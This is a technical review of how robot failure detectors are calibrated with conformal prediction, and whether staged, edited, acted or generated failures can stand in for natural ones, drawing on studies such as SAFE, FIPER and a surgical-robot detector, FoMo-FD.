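# Whether simulated or deliberately induced robot failures can stand in for real failures in calibration

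## Why would anyone calibrate a robot's failure detector on failures that were staged?

A learned robot policy is a neural network that turns what a robot senses (usually camera images, joint positions and a written instruction) into motor commands. Engineers train it on recorded demonstrations instead of programming each movement by hand. The most general policies, vision-language-action models or VLAs, start from networks pretrained on images and text. They can attempt tasks that nobody demonstrated to them, but they often fail. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) reports that VLAs succeed 80 to 90% of the time on familiar tasks and 30 to 60% on unfamiliar ones. In some of the paper's recordings, the gripper misses the object and the robot goes on to the placing step anyway, holding nothing.

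A runtime failure detector is a second program that monitors the policy while it controls the robot. During each run, meaning one attempt at a task, it repeatedly computes a failure score that rises as the run looks more like a failure. Once the score reaches a threshold, the detector raises an alarm, and the robot can stop, back up or call for a person. If the threshold is constant, the highest score in the run determines whether the alarm is raised, so that maximum can be treated as the score of the whole run.

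A failure detector's miss rate is the share of failed runs in which it raises no alarm, and its false alarm rate is the share of successful runs in which it raises one. Lowering the alarm threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms. Calibration means choosing the threshold from recorded runs so that one of these rates stays below a chosen limit. The two errors are rarely equally serious. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) point out in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* that a needless warning may be only an inconvenience, while a missed one can be catastrophic. Even so, designers mostly limit the false alarm rate first and accept whatever misses follow.

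### Thresholds from successful runs

The usual tool is conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a sample of past scores into a bound on the next one. It assumes nothing about the shape of the scores' distribution, but it does assume exchangeability, meaning that calibration runs and future runs could trade places without changing their joint distribution. Independent runs of one policy under the same conditions satisfy this. SAFE, the detector from Gu and colleagues, is a small network that reads the internal activations of a VLA. They record how its score changes over time in successful calibration runs, then set an upper limit that a new successful run stays under from start to finish with probability 1 − α, where α is the false alarm rate the user will accept. FIPER, introduced by Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*,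 combines a score for unfamiliar observations with a score for indecision among the actions the policy proposes. It is also calibrated on successes alone, with 50 runs per simulated task and 10 per hardware task. Both methods bound only the false alarm rate. Römer and colleagues write that their theorem concerns successes, and that for a matching result about failures they "would have to assume the availability of failure data".

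Their comparison of threshold types suggests how much the miss rate can vary. They derived three kinds of threshold from the same successful runs and averaged the results over five tasks. A time-varying band missed 28% of failures with a 16% false alarm rate, a constant threshold missed 41% with a 13% false alarm rate, and a simpler time-varying quantile missed 9% with a 35% false alarm rate. The theorem covers only the band and the constant threshold. Someone with only successful runs could not have known in advance how these miss rates would differ.

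### Thresholds from failed runs

The conformal argument works just as well with the roles reversed. Failure-side calibration sets the threshold from the scores of failed runs to bound the miss rate. Luo and colleagues used it for driver warnings and robotic grasping, and Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) used it for quadcopters in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*.

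Take n failed runs, note the score of each, and suppose that these runs are exchangeable with the next failed run. Sort all n + 1 scores from lowest to highest. The newcomer is equally likely to land in any position, so each position has probability 1/(n + 1). Now choose a tolerable miss rate β, let k be the whole part of β(n + 1), set the threshold at the k-th smallest of the n calibration scores, and alarm at or above it. The detector misses the new failure only if its score falls strictly below the threshold, which puts it among the k lowest of the n + 1. Therefore

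P(miss) ≤ k/(n + 1) ≤ β.

Without ties the first sign is an equality. Ties can only help, because a score equal to the threshold triggers the alarm.

For β = 0.05 and n = 19, the product β(n + 1) is exactly 1, so k = 1 and the threshold is the lowest of the 19 failure scores. A new failure falls below it only if it scores lowest of the twenty, which has a 1 in 20 chance. With 18 failures, the product is 0.95, which rounds down to k = 0, so no failure score can serve as the threshold. The only deterministic rule of this kind that still keeps the bound is to alarm on every run. Setting a threshold therefore requires at least 1/β − 1 failures, which is 9 for a miss rate of 10%, 19 for 5%, and 99 for 1%.

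A cleverer rule would not avoid this minimum. Luo and colleagues prove that a warning system which works from the order of the scores, has T failures to learn from and keeps its miss rate at ε must have a false alarm rate of at least 1 − (1 + T)ε. With ten failures and a 5% target, that means false alarms in at least 45% of successful runs. Even with the minimum of 19 failures, the threshold depends entirely on the least typical one, so a single odd failure with a low score can lower it. This remains true until there are 39 failures, because k stays at 1 until then. From experience, Luo and colleagues suggest using about 1.5 times the minimum, or about 30 failures for a 5% target.

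The bound on missed failures holds however good the score is, but a bad score causes more false alarms. In simulated flights, Feldman and colleagues calibrated on 25 failed runs at a time and tried three scores: distance to known unsafe states, distance to known safe states, and the difference between the two. The bound held with all three. The false alarm rate was lowest with the difference and high with distance to safe states alone, because an unfamiliar starting position could set off an alarm.

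Their work also extends the single-state bound to whole runs, in which the detector makes hundreds of decisions that are not independent. A person watches each demonstration and stops it when it becomes unsafe, and the state at that moment provides the calibration score. If the detector gives no warning at any point in a failed run, it also gives none at the final state, so the share of runs it misses cannot exceed the share of final states it misses. Multiplying this bound by the policy's failure rate limits how often a run fails without warning, which is probably the figure an operator wants most. If one run in ten fails and the detector misses at most 5% of failures, at most one run in 200 fails without warning.

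But the 5% is an average over all the sets of 19 failures that one might have collected, and a detector calibrated on one particular set may miss more. If scores are independent and have no ties, setting the threshold at the lowest of 19 failure scores gives a detector whose true miss rate exceeds 10% with probability 0.9¹⁹, or about 14%. Luo and colleagues consider this kind of average guarantee well suited to an individual driver, who will seldom face more than one collision, but less reassuring for a company with a large fleet, where misses may occur together. To be 90% confident that a particular detector's miss rate is at most 5%, one needs 45 failures even with the threshold at the lowest score, because 0.95ⁿ first drops below 0.1 at n = 45.

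### Why failures run short

A policy good enough to deploy fails so rarely that collecting even 19 or 45 failures is slow. Gu and colleagues left one simulated task, picking up a Coke can, out of their tests because the policy succeeded 98% of the time. At that rate, collecting 19 failures takes about 950 runs, and collecting the 99 needed for a 1% miss rate takes nearly 5,000. A simulator can finish these runs overnight, but on hardware someone has to reset the scene after every attempt and repair whatever breaks.

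Weak policies fail more often, so failures are easier to collect from them. The same researchers collected 30 failed runs for each of 13 tasks on a real robot arm, 390 in all, with a VLA that they had not adapted to those tasks. But Feldman and colleagues base their bound on the distribution of errors that one given policy makes. Improving the policy changes that distribution, so strictly speaking, failures must be collected again, and the improved policy produces them less often.

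*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (Ward, Ho and colleagues, 2026) studies a two-armed robot that plugs cables into data-centre equipment while a technician steers it from over 7,000 miles away. The recordings contain 97 normal runs and 9 failures, mostly dropped cables. The researchers set their thresholds on normal runs and kept the 9 failures for testing. If they had calibrated on those failures instead, the rank argument could not have guaranteed a miss rate below 10%, and they would have had no failures left for testing.

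Many detectors learn their score from failed runs, and a failure used for training ordinarily cannot be used for calibration too. Feldman and colleagues found a way to use the same failures for both when the score is based on the distance to the nearest recorded failure. Most learned scores do not allow this, so developers have to divide their failures between training and calibration.

In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on the internal activations of VLAs and tried to limit the rates of both missed failures and false alarms. They count a failure as caught only if the alarm comes no later than the moment when the mistake becomes apparent. Their calibration method, Learn-then-Test, accepts a candidate threshold only if the calibration runs give strong enough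 evidence that it meets both limits. With 90% probability, every threshold it accepts meets them. If it accepts none, it abstains.

They could apply it to only one of their three sources of data, the simulated benchmark LIBERO-X. This had yielded 1,258 failures in 2,180 runs, but after the split into training, validation, calibration and test sets each calibration set held between 92 and 120 failures and between 66 and 90 successes. They repeated the procedure over 14 such splits:

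| False alarm target | Splits certified | Early detection certified | Early detection achieved on familiar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 of 14 | none | – |
| 15% | 7 of 14 | 15% | 39% |
| 30% | 7 of 14 | 45% | 68% |
| 50% | 10 of 14 | 65% | 85% |

Across false alarm targets from 15% to 50%, the method abstained on 4 to 7 of the 14 splits. These counts make it look somewhat better than it is, because for each false alarm target Podolinsky and colleagues report the highest detection target that at least half of the splits could certify. A higher detection target would have led to more abstentions. Even so, the best certificate in the table allows the detector to miss 35% of failures or catch them too late, and to raise false alarms in half of successful runs.

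The detector is part of the trouble because it does not separate failures from successes well enough. But the gap between the last two columns largely reflects the size of the calibration sets. The method tests many thresholds, so it requires each to pass at a significance level of 0.0025 to guard against passes by chance. Certifying a 5% miss rate therefore takes 117 failures with no misses, because 117 is the smallest n for which 0.95ⁿ is below 0.0025. Most sets of 92 to 120 failures would be too small even with a perfect detector. Whenever Podolinsky and colleagues got a certificate, both targets held on new runs of familiar tasks. On tasks absent from calibration, where exchangeability fails, the detection target held in 57 to 90% of certified splits.

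The two data sets they left out each had too few runs of one kind. LIBERO-10, an older simulated benchmark, gave only a few tens of failures per split. The real robot had enough failures, 254 in 399 runs, but each calibration set contained just 12 to 14 successes, too few to certify the false alarm rate as well as detection. Guaranteeing both requires enough successes and enough failures, and a policy that mostly works will run short of failures.

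### Making failures to order

When real failures are too scarce for calibration, the obvious remedy is to produce more. Podolinsky and colleagues blocked part of the camera's view in half of their runs because both of their policies rarely failed on the original LIBERO-10, but they still ended up with too few failures. Feldman and colleagues suggest gathering failures in simulation, where a crash damages nothing. Römer and colleagues argue that producing failures is often impossible because it would endanger the robot and its surroundings, yet to test FIPER they made their policies fail by changing block sizes, moving targets and twisting a rope. Ward and colleagues had only 9 failures on hardware but 2,048 from a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block, which they forced by recolouring the block or reducing its friction.

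Calling all such examples "simulated" or "artificial" failures confuses what caused a failure with where it happened. A natural failure happens without anyone intervening to cause it, whereas someone causes a staged failure on purpose. Either kind can happen on hardware or in a simulator, and any failure in a simulator is a simulated failure, whatever its cause. All four combinations occur in the work above.

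| | On hardware | In a simulator |
|---|---|---|
| **Natural** | Robot drops a cable in a data centre (Ward and colleagues) | VLA fails a LIBERO-10 task from its standard starting position (Gu and colleagues) |
| **Staged** | Robot fails to fold a rope that researchers have twisted beforehand (Römer and colleagues) | Robot fails to place a block after researchers remove its friction (Ward and colleagues) |

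Natural and staged failures differ in how they came about, which a recording may not reveal. A rope can lie awkwardly by chance or because a researcher twisted it to defeat the policy, and the two videos might look identical. But such ropes turn up more or less often depending on whether the failures are natural or staged, and the rank argument depends on that frequency. A real failure, the kind whose miss rate matters to the people around the robot, is a natural failure on hardware in the conditions of use. If a detector is calibrated on any other kind of failure, the bound of β holds for real failures only to the extent that the scores of the two kinds are exchangeable.

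## How are robot failures staged, and what does each method change?

Staged failures can differ from real ones in five ways. Their causes may occur in different proportions, because the experimenter decides how many dropped objects and how many blocked cameras to produce. They may be more or less severe. The policy may respond differently, or there may be no policy in control. The sensors may record something that a real failure would not produce. The experimenter's settings, rather than what happened, may determine the label and the onset time, which is the moment from which a run counts as failing. Differences in labelling change which runs and alarms count towards the miss rate, and the other four change the distribution of failure scores.

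### Disturbing a run

The most direct method leaves the policy in control and changes its surroundings. Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, tested a detector on 90 natural and 230 induced failures. Two of their tasks ran in a simulator and two on a research version of the da Vinci surgical robot. In some runs they displaced the tissue, held it in place or added a stray needle. In the simulator they made a grasped needle slip by giving it its own velocity. They also altered the camera input, drawing blood droplets and blur over both images or repeating old frames to mimic a frozen camera.

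The policy reacts to such a disturbance much as it would in use, which is the method's main strength. However, the proportions of failures are artificial. Each kind has 20 examples in simulation and 10 on hardware. These equal numbers suit a comparison between kinds but don't show how often each would occur in an operating theatre. In the tissue task, the policy succeeded in all 20 undisturbed runs, so the researchers had to induce all 40 failures. The drawn blood is also unrealistic, since a real splash might reach only one lens and would leave blood on the tissue too.

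Huang and colleagues induced other failures by altering the policy's commands before they reached the robot. An override opened the gripper while it held a ring, and a constant bias pushed the instrument sideways. Altered gains made movements larger or smaller than the policy had commanded, and cross-axis coupling turned part of a movement along one axis into movement along another.

These faults resemble those of imperfect hardware, such as the mismatches between command and motion caused by the cables that drive surgical instruments, but they do not resemble a policy's own mistakes. When a policy misjudges where a needle is, the robot goes where the policy sent it, so command and motion agree. When an override opens the gripper, the policy is still commanding it to stay closed. A detector that receives both commands and images can use this mismatch, which can make the induced failure unrealistically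 easy to detect. In simulated needle pickup with altered gains and coupling, Huang and colleagues' detector caught all 20 failures from the wrist camera when it had the commands as input and 11 without them. The same induced failure can be unrealistically hard for a detector that reads the policy's internal activations, as SAFE does, because those activations may look normal until the policy reacts to the dropped object.

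### Editing a success

Editing starts from a run that worked. The best-known generator of edited failures is FailGen, which Duan, Pumacay and colleagues (2024), in *AHA*, built to train a vision-language model, or VLM: a network that takes images and text and answers in text. Their model, AHA, judges whether a robot has completed a step and, if not, explains why. The training data come from the simulator RLBench, which stores each demonstration as a short series of keyframes, the poses that the gripper has to pass through. FailGen replays the demonstration after one of seven changes:

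- it omits the gripper command, so the robot grasps nothing;
- it releases the gripper shortly after the grasp, so the object slips;
- it shifts a keyframe along one axis;
- it tilts a keyframe by the wrong angle;
- it suppresses a rotation that the task needs;
- it plays the keyframes in the wrong order;
- it applies the keyframes for one object to another.

FailGen applies every change at every keyframe, and the simulator's success check shows which combinations make the task fail. This produced 49,000 image-question pairs from 79 tasks.

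Duan and colleagues drew up the seven modes after reviewing large public robot datasets and watching policies fail, so the causes are realistic, but their proportions depend on how many keyframes a task has and how many of the edits make it fail. No policy is involved, and after the edit the replay continues through the remaining keyframes as if nothing had happened. Some learned policies also continue after an error, like the one in the SAFE recordings that went on to the placing step with an empty gripper. Others hesitate or try again, and a failure score may depend heavily on which of these the robot does.

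Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Cross-Environment Failure Reasoning Data for Vision-Language Robotic Manipulation*, made similar edits in RLBench to train a VLM called Guardian. They also wanted failures from real recordings, but judged image editing and generation too limited to change what the robot did in them. Instead, they used a language model or a simple rule to rewrite some instructions so that the recorded action no longer fulfilled them. In other examples, they replaced the final image with a copy of the starting one, so that the robot appeared to have achieved nothing. The images are real, but the robot in them is acting competently. These examples can teach a model to compare an outcome with an instruction. However, they contain only images from before and after the action, so they can't be used to study when a failure begins or how a failure score rises as a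 run goes wrong.

Pacaud and colleagues compared the proportions of failure types in their generated data with those in natural failures. They ran one policy on 92 RLBench tasks, labelled three failures per task by hand, and found a similar distribution. This is better evidence than most generators have, but it covers a single policy in a simulator, and taking three failures from every task gives tasks the policy rarely fails the same weight as those it often fails.

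*FailSafe* (Lin, Duan et al., 2025) generates a recovery along with each failure. In the simulator ManiSkill, a motion planner moves the arm through poses A, B, C and D. FailSafe either replaces one pose, so that the arm travels A, B′, C, D, or makes the arm stall for a while. If the task then fails, the program pairs a pose on the faulty path with one on the correct path and replays the task through both. It keeps the example only if the replay succeeds. Three tasks with a cube yielded 131,000 failure-recovery pairs.

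Lin and colleagues say that their random injection closely mimics the unexpected mistakes of VLAs, but the mix of failures in their data depends on the chosen noise ranges, how much error each task tolerates and which failures a correction can undo. Rotation errors, for example, make up less than 1% of the failures in picking up the cube but 49% in pushing it. The data also exclude any deviation whose damage no single correction can repair, such as knocking the cube out of reach, although an operator might want an alarm for these failures most.

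### Acting out a mistake

People can also make the mistakes themselves. To record the BotFails dataset for *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering*, Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026) steered a small robot arm by moving a second arm that it copies. The dataset covers ten tasks, from pouring coffee to soldering, with deliberate anomalies in each. Some anomalies are failures, such as a spilled cup, and others are harmless, such as a person walking past in the background. Every frame is labeled. A script can also replace the operator. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026), a benchmark that pools 14 public sources, describes the 30 real-robot episodes in the older REFLECT dataset as household tasks that follow a script with a fixed outcome. All 30 are failures, and each comes with a written explanation.

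Acted failures have real light, friction and contact, which are hard to reproduce by editing recordings, but no policy controls the robot. An operator who means to spill a cup moves without the hesitation an uncertain policy might show, and some detectors cannot compute a score without a policy. Rolland and colleagues could not test one of their comparison methods on BotFails because it checks whether a policy's successive action plans agree, and BotFails has no such plans. They therefore added soldering runs by a learned policy. They write that these runs contain fewer kinds of failure but better reflect real execution.

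### Generating a video

The newest method uses a world model, a network that predicts the camera images a given robot motion would produce. *Learning Actionable Manipulation Recovery via Counterfactual Failure Synthesis* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) alters successful real demonstrations by delaying, weakening or preventing the closing of the gripper, or by adding random noise to its horizontal position. The world model then renders the result.

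Santhosh, Sathe and Jhunjhunwala (2026), in *FailureGen*, transfer the faulty motion from a recorded failure (the donor) into the scene of a successful run (the host). In their industrial task, a two-armed robot picks up a reel of electronic components, passes it from one arm to the other and stacks it. They combined 27 donors with two hosts each and rendered every combination twice, which gave 108 clips. A failure appeared in 75 of these, but in six of the 75 it differed from the intended one, so the team labelled each clip by what it showed.

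Every faulty motion came from a recording, but the proportions of failure types changed. Dropped handovers made up 28% of the failures in the training recordings and 40% of those in the generated clips. The 75 clips come from 23 donors, and some differ only in the random seed, so they are not independent failures and are not exchangeable with the next real failure.

The images a world model generates after contact are also guesses. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) reports that robot world models are insensitive to failure and predict success too often, and improves them by training on altered replays whose outcomes the researchers had checked by executing them. Without that training, a model would be most likely to miss subtle failures. It might show a slightly misaligned grasp as a good one, so that only gross errors still looked like failures.

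The methods compare as follows:

| Method | Frequency of causes | Severity | Policy's response | Sensor data | Label and onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disturbed objects, scene or sensors | Experimenter's choice | Size of the disturbance | Genuine | Genuine unless the images are altered | Original labels in simulation, annotators on hardware |
| Altered commands | Experimenter's choice | Size of the override or bias | Genuine, but to an error it did not make | Command and motion disagree | Same as above |
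| Edited simulation (FailGen) | Number of edits that break the task | Size of the edit | None | Simulated images | Known edit plus success check |
| Relabelled recordings (Guardian) | Set by the editing rules | Competent action, wrong outcome | Taken from a success | Real images of a success | Known edit, no onset |
| Acted mistakes (BotFails) | Operator's choice | Operator's choice | None | Genuine | Frame by frame |
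| Simulation with recovery (FailSafe) | Noise ranges and filters | Only what a correction can undo | None | Simulated images | Known deviation plus success check |
| Generated video (FailureGen) | Choice of donors and hosts | Copied from donors, then altered by the new scene | None | Predicted images | Visible event |

### Which failures get through

Most of these methods keep only the disturbances that made the task fail. Real failures are selected the same way, so the bias comes from which disturbances the experimenter tries. Suppose a cause c occurs with frequency p(c) in use and makes a run fail with probability f(c). Its share of real failures is then proportional to p(c)f(c), while its share of staged failures is proportional to q(c)f(c), where q(c) is the frequency with which the experimenter applies it. An experimenter who needs failures will favour large disturbances, because most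 runs with small ones succeed and are discarded.

In a hypothetical example, a slight misalignment occurs in 20% of runs and causes 5% of those runs to fail, while a large one occurs in 0.1% of runs and causes 90% of those to fail. Slight misalignments then cause about 92% of real failures. If an experimenter induces both equally often and keeps only the failed runs, slight misalignments cause only about 5% of the staged failures. A detector that misses 30% of failures from slight misalignments and 2% of those from large ones would then miss about 3.5% of the staged failures and 28% of the real ones.

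Quality checks can add to this bias. Li and colleagues used only kinds of failure that current world models can reproduce reliably, and made each change large enough to see. They then kept a clip only if, among other checks, a VLM also labeled it a failure. This removes any failure too subtle for that VLM to detect, so a detector built on a similar model would be tested without its hardest cases.

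The speed of a failure matters as well as its size. An override opens a gripper at once, whereas a real grip may loosen gradually. Huang and colleagues' detector scores windows of eight time steps, or about 0.8 seconds on the real robot. A 4-centimetre slip that takes a fifth of a second can fall entirely within one window, but if it takes 20 seconds, each window contains only 1.6 millimetres of movement, which may be hard to tell from ordinary variation. Even edited failures are faint at first, and Lin and colleagues start searching for corrections at the tenth step because failures are hard to detect before then.

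A gradual failure also has no obvious onset. Huang and colleagues set the onset by averaging three annotators' judgements, except for induced failures in simulation, which kept their original labels. They count a failure as caught only if the score exceeds the threshold at or after the onset, so a later onset can turn a detection into a miss.

### Traces of the construction

A detector may also learn to recognise the method used to stage a failure instead of the failure itself. Navasardyan and colleagues warn that this can happen whenever the construction procedure determines the label, because any trace of the procedure then reveals the label. In some of Guardian's training examples, the final image is a copy of the first, so the two match pixel for pixel. In a real attempt that achieves nothing, the arm will usually have moved, and camera noise alone would make the images differ. A model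 could classify all the copied-image examples correctly by learning that identical images mean failure, without learning anything about failed attempts.

Generated video offers a detector a similar shortcut. In the industrial study, Santhosh and colleagues used labels from the generated clips only at moments of active failure, and took all examples of normal operation from real video. During training, a labelled generated image therefore always meant failure. The detector cannot have relied on this alone, because it improved on real recordings, which have no generation artefacts. But it may have learned the shortcut as well as the real signs of failure. Generated failures would then score higher than real ones. This would do no harm in a test on real video, but a threshold set on generated clips would be too high for real failures. One remedy is to put successes through the same process,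 as Santhosh and colleagues did in a second study on three other tasks. They also rendered clips in which the host kept its own motion, so generated video did not always mean failure.

### Training on staged failures and calibrating on them

Despite these flaws, staged failures have advantages. FailGen can produce a rare fault on demand, and the step it changed is known. FailSafe also supplies the correction, which real recordings rarely include. Simulation is safer and cheaper too, and the difference in cost shows in *RoboFAC* (2025), a dataset with 8,960 failures from simulation and 480 from real robots.

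Most makers of such data want to train detectors, and the results for that purpose are encouraging but mixed. Trained on robot failures from simulation alone, AHA beat the second-best model, GPT-4o with five worked examples in its prompt, by an average of 10.3 percentage points over four measures and three datasets. Two of those datasets are simulated. On the third, RoboFail, which comes from a real arm, AHA led by 4.9 points and judged success or failure correctly in 64% of cases, against 57% for GPT-4o. RoboFail is the dataset behind REFLECT and its failures are also staged, so AHA's result shows transfer from simulation to hardware, but not from staged failures to natural ones.

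Other results suggest that the mix of training data matters. Pacaud and colleagues found that training on simulated failures alone raised accuracy on RoboFail from 65% to 69% but lowered it on another real dataset from 75% to 66%. Adding the relabelled real recordings raised the two figures to 78% and 85%. A detector trained with FailureGen's clips caught 33 of 36 failures in real recordings, compared with 28 without the clips, and its false alarms in 41 clean runs fell from 5 to 0, although the two versions also differed in how long they trained. *World Models Dream of Success* found altered replays more useful than fresh policy failures for repairing a world model, at the one data budget it tested. However, Navasardyan and colleagues found that all five specialised failure detectors they tested did worse across the study's sources than the general models they were built on.

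For training, staged failures only need to share enough features with real ones for the detector to learn to score failures above successes. The detector can learn this even if the staged failures are too severe or occur in the wrong proportions. If it learns the wrong thing, a test on real runs will reveal it, and a threshold chosen on real runs can compensate for a general shift in the scores.

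Failure-side calibration sets the threshold from the failure scores, so staged failures need to score like real ones, especially at the low end, where the threshold lies. A hypothetical detector might score every success below 0.2, every real failure between 0.4 and 0.7, and every staged failure between 0.75 and 0.95. Its training has succeeded, since a threshold of 0.3 would make no errors. But calibrating on 19 staged failures would put the threshold at 0.75 or higher, and the detector would miss every real failure. Collecting another 1,900 staged failures would not help, because none of them would score below 0.75.

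## Do detectors catch staged failures more often than natural ones?

The most direct test is to run one detector, with one threshold, on natural and staged failures of the same robot, as Huang and colleagues did with their surgical detector, FoMo-FD. Using images from a camera on the robot's wrist, it missed 3 of 230 staged failures (1.3%) and 11 of 90 natural ones (12.2%). Testing it only on staged failures would therefore have underestimated the miss rate on natural ones by a factor of about nine. However, the two groups contain different kinds of failure, which may explain part of the difference.

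### One detector, both kinds of failure

FoMo-FD learns from successful demonstrations how the camera image should change over an eight-step window of a task. Given four images and the commands that follow them, a network learns to turn random noise into a plausible encoding of the window's final image. To score a new window, the detector runs the network backwards, turning the encoding of the actual final image into noise. Ordinary outcomes end up closer to the centre of the noise distribution than surprising ones, so the failure score is the squared distance from the centre.

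The researchers trained a separate policy for each of four tasks, two in a simulator (picking up a needle and placing a ring over a post) and two on hardware (pulling back tissue and inserting a shunt, which is a small tube). For each task and camera, they set the threshold at the highest score from 19 successful runs. By the rank argument, a new successful run then has at most a 5% chance of setting off a false alarm. In 80 more successful runs, the wrist camera produced two false alarms, and a fixed camera that viewed the whole workspace produced none.

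With these thresholds, the wrist camera caught 87.8% of natural failures and 98.7% of induced ones. The fixed camera caught 20.0% and 56.5%. The wrist camera missed 14 of the 320 failures, and 11 of those 14 were natural. If the misses were random, 11 or more would be natural only about once in 10,000 times. That calculation overstates the evidence because it treats every failure as independent, even though half of the misses come from a single kind of failure.

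FoMo-FD also took longer to detect natural failures. Weighting the average delay for each kind of failure by the number caught gives about 1.6 seconds from onset to alarm for natural failures and 0.8 seconds for induced ones. Drawn-on blood set off the alarm within a tenth of a second, but a misaligned ring took 2.3 seconds when the detector caught it.

### Which failures account for the gap

Huang and colleagues sort their failures into 20 modes and describe the interventions behind 15 of them. The other five modes contain exactly 90 runs, the number of natural failures: dropped needles, insecure grasps of the needle, insecure grasps of the ring, rings out of line with the post, and shunts out of line for insertion. Grouping all the runs by broad category shows where the two origins differ:

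| Category | Wrist, natural | Wrist, induced | Fixed, natural | Fixed, induced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 58 of 60 | 29 of 30 | 12 of 60 | 10 of 30 |
| Spatial error | 21 of 30 | 20 of 20 | 6 of 30 | 3 of 20 |
| Scene disturbance | – | 79 of 80 | – | 62 of 80 |
| Sensing or actuation | – | 99 of 100 | – | 55 of 100 |
| **All** | **79 of 90** | **227 of 230** | **18 of 90** | **130 of 230** |

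Using the wrist camera, the detector caught 97% of both natural and induced grasp failures, so staging made no visible difference. Detection rates did differ for spatial errors, mostly because of misaligned rings, which account for 7 of the 11 natural failures it missed. Without those 7, it would have caught 66 of 70 natural failures, or 94%.

The induced and natural spatial errors also differ in kind. All 20 induced ones come from starting the needle in an unfamiliar place, which may look odd in many images. In a natural error such as a ring coming down slightly beside its post, the ring moves as commanded and probably looks almost right. Testing whether staging itself makes such errors easier to detect would require inducing misalignments and comparing them with the natural ones. The experiment does show that the failures the researchers chose to induce were easier to detect, as a group,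 than those the policies produced by themselves.

The choice of failures explains even more of the fixed camera's gap. In the two categories that contain natural failures, the camera caught 20% of natural failures and 26% of induced ones. In the other two categories, which contain only induced failures, it caught 65%, including all 40 runs with drawn-on blood. Most of the 36-point gap therefore comes from adding conspicuous failures that have no natural counterpart in the sample.

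The robot's commands also help the detector more with induced failures than with natural ones. Huang and colleagues tested a version of FoMo-FD that uses only images. With the wrist camera, the number of failures it caught fell from 79 to 73 for natural failures and from 227 to 194 for induced ones, which narrowed the gap in detection rates from 11 percentage points to 3. Several of the largest drops were in modes where the intervention makes the images disagree with the commands. These include altered gains and coupling, slipping rings (from 20 of 20 caught to 13), and frozen cameras (from 9 of 10 to 2). The detector caught 13 misaligned-ring failures with the commands and 14 without them.

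Two features of the experiment make even the detection rate on natural failures hard to apply to an operating theatre. The first is that the mix of failures is artificial, for the natural modes as well as the induced ones. In the ring task, FoMo-FD caught all 20 insecure grasps and 13 of 20 misalignments. Its detection rate on natural failures in that task could therefore be anywhere from 65% to 100%, depending on how often the policy makes each mistake. Reweighting by failure mode could correct for this if someone knew the true proportions.

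The way onsets were labelled may also contribute to the difference. In the simulator, annotators marked onsets by eye for natural failures but not for induced ones. If they tended to mark onsets late, some catches would have been counted as misses, mostly among natural failures. On hardware, where annotators timed both kinds, FoMo-FD still caught a smaller share of natural failures (8 of 10) than of induced ones (68 of 70). With only ten natural failures, though, this is a weak check.

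### Detectors that do better on natural failures

Induced failures are not easier for every detector to catch. Huang and colleagues ran several other detectors on the same recordings, and their counts for each failure mode can be split into induced and natural failures in the same way. Two of these detectors, logpZO and RND, flag unfamiliar observations. A vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, assesses the video as it accumulates. Action ensemble uncertainty measures changes in disagreement among three policies for the same task, and action-chunk entropy measures the spread of actions proposed by one policy.

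| Detector | Natural failures caught | Induced failures caught | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FoMo-FD, wrist | 79 of 90 (88%) | 227 of 230 (99%) | 2.5% |
| FoMo-FD without commands, wrist | 73 of 90 (81%) | 194 of 230 (84%) | 3.8% |
| logpZO, wrist | 52 of 90 (58%) | 146 of 230 (63%) | 2.5% |
| RND, wrist | 31 of 90 (34%) | 104 of 230 (45%) | 2.5% |
| VLM, wrist | 18 of 90 (20%) | 39 of 230 (17%) | 16.2% |
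| Action ensemble uncertainty | 48 of 90 (53%) | 55 of 230 (24%) | 2.5% |
| Action-chunk entropy | 48 of 90 (53%) | 46 of 230 (20%) | 0.0% |

Both detectors based on the policy's uncertainty caught more than half of the natural failures but less than a quarter of the induced ones. The gap is largest in needle pickup, where ensemble uncertainty caught 36 of 40 natural failures and 5 of 80 induced ones. A likely reason is that when a policy fumbles a grasp by itself, its actions are often uncertain. When an experimenter makes a well-held needle slip or overlays blood on the image, the policies in the ensemble may still predict similar actions.

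Induced failures can therefore bias the estimated miss rate in either direction, depending on the detector. The miss rate measured on these induced failures would be far too low for FoMo-FD and far too high for ensemble uncertainty (76% instead of 47%). An overestimate is safer, because if induced failures score lower than natural ones, a threshold calibrated on them will also be lower, which causes extra false alarms instead of extra misses. But telling which case applies requires some natural failures for comparison.

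### Staging and simulation are separate questions

Of the 90 natural failures in the surgical study, 80 happened in a simulator, so the study tests the effect of staging far more than the effect of simulation. In the simulator, FoMo-FD's wrist camera caught 71 of 80 natural failures and 159 of 160 induced ones, so the gap exists even when both kinds are simulated. The near-equal rates for induced failures in simulation and on hardware (159 of 160 and 68 of 70) are weak evidence about the effect of simulation, because the tasks were different and both rates are close to 100%.

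*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) examines simulation more closely. It evaluates monitors that read a VLA's internal activations, using AUROC, the probability that a monitor scores a randomly chosen failure higher than a randomly chosen success (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation). On two hardware tasks, one kind of monitor reached only 0.70 and 0.60. These monitors were trained on at most 11 failures of one task and 14 of the other, so a shortage of data might have explained the poor results.

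To test whether sample size explained the difference, the researchers drew equally small samples from simulated runs and repeated the procedure. The monitors for simulated runs still reached median AUROCs of 0.86 to 1.00, so sample size was not the main cause. The researchers attribute the difference to how much of each failure is recorded. On hardware, an operator stops a failing attempt early, so only 9 to 14% of the frames, about two seconds, come after the failure begins.

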